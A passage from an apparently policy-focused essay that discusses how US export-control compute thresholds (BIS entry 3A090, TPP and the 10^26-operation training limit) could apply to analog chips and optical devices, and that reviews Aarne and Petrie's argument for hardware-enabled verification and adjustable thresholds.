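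Broader wording, by contrast, would immediately affect real products. If BIS deleted the word "digital" from entry 3A090, a camera chip with 29 analog arrays could exceed the main threshold, although it holds only about 30 million weights. A carelessly worded equivalence clause could even cover a glass lens, which performs a Fourier transform, a standard calculation in image processing, on the light that passes through it. For an image of 1,000 by 1,000 points, a computer needs about 100 million operations to do what the lens does in about a nanosecond. At 8 bits, the lens would therefore have a TPP of about 800,000, or 50 times that of an H100.

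Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make a more general argument for imperfect thresholds. They propose adding a secure processor to AI chips so that countries could verify how others use them. Countries would first have to agree on which chips to cover, which Aarne and Petrie consider feasible because the October 2023 revision of 3A090 seems to have covered the relevant chips. Their evidence is that buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling.

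The H20 weakens that evidence, since Nvidia was still legally selling billions of dollars' worth of the chips when the paper appeared in April 2025. But the H20 was slow at training, so the revised thresholds did work for training, though not for running models.

Aarne and Petrie also answer the objection that better algorithms make any compute limit obsolete. They argue that the same algorithms help developers with the most computing power, who should therefore stay ahead and can use their more capable models to develop defences. Rules would then need to keep up with the most capable models as they improve, rather than hold capabilities below a fixed level forever. This argument supports keeping a measure based on computing power but not a fixed threshold, and they expect countries to monitor and renegotiate thresholds continually.

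The case for waiting is strongest for the chip controls, because BIS can amend them quickly and a new kind of computer would take years to reach a useful scale. It is weaker for the training thresholds, because models that advance the frontier are already trained with fewer than 10^26 operations on ordinary hardware, and state officials cannot change that number themselves.

Waiting also depends on governments noticing when the situation changes. A developer whose unconventional machine falls outside a rule's definition has no duty to report it under that rule, so officials would have to learn about it from published research, company announcements or their own enquiries. BIS could prepare with little effort by stating how to determine an analog chip's bit length. This would remove some uncertainty for manufacturers without bringing any new category of product under control.
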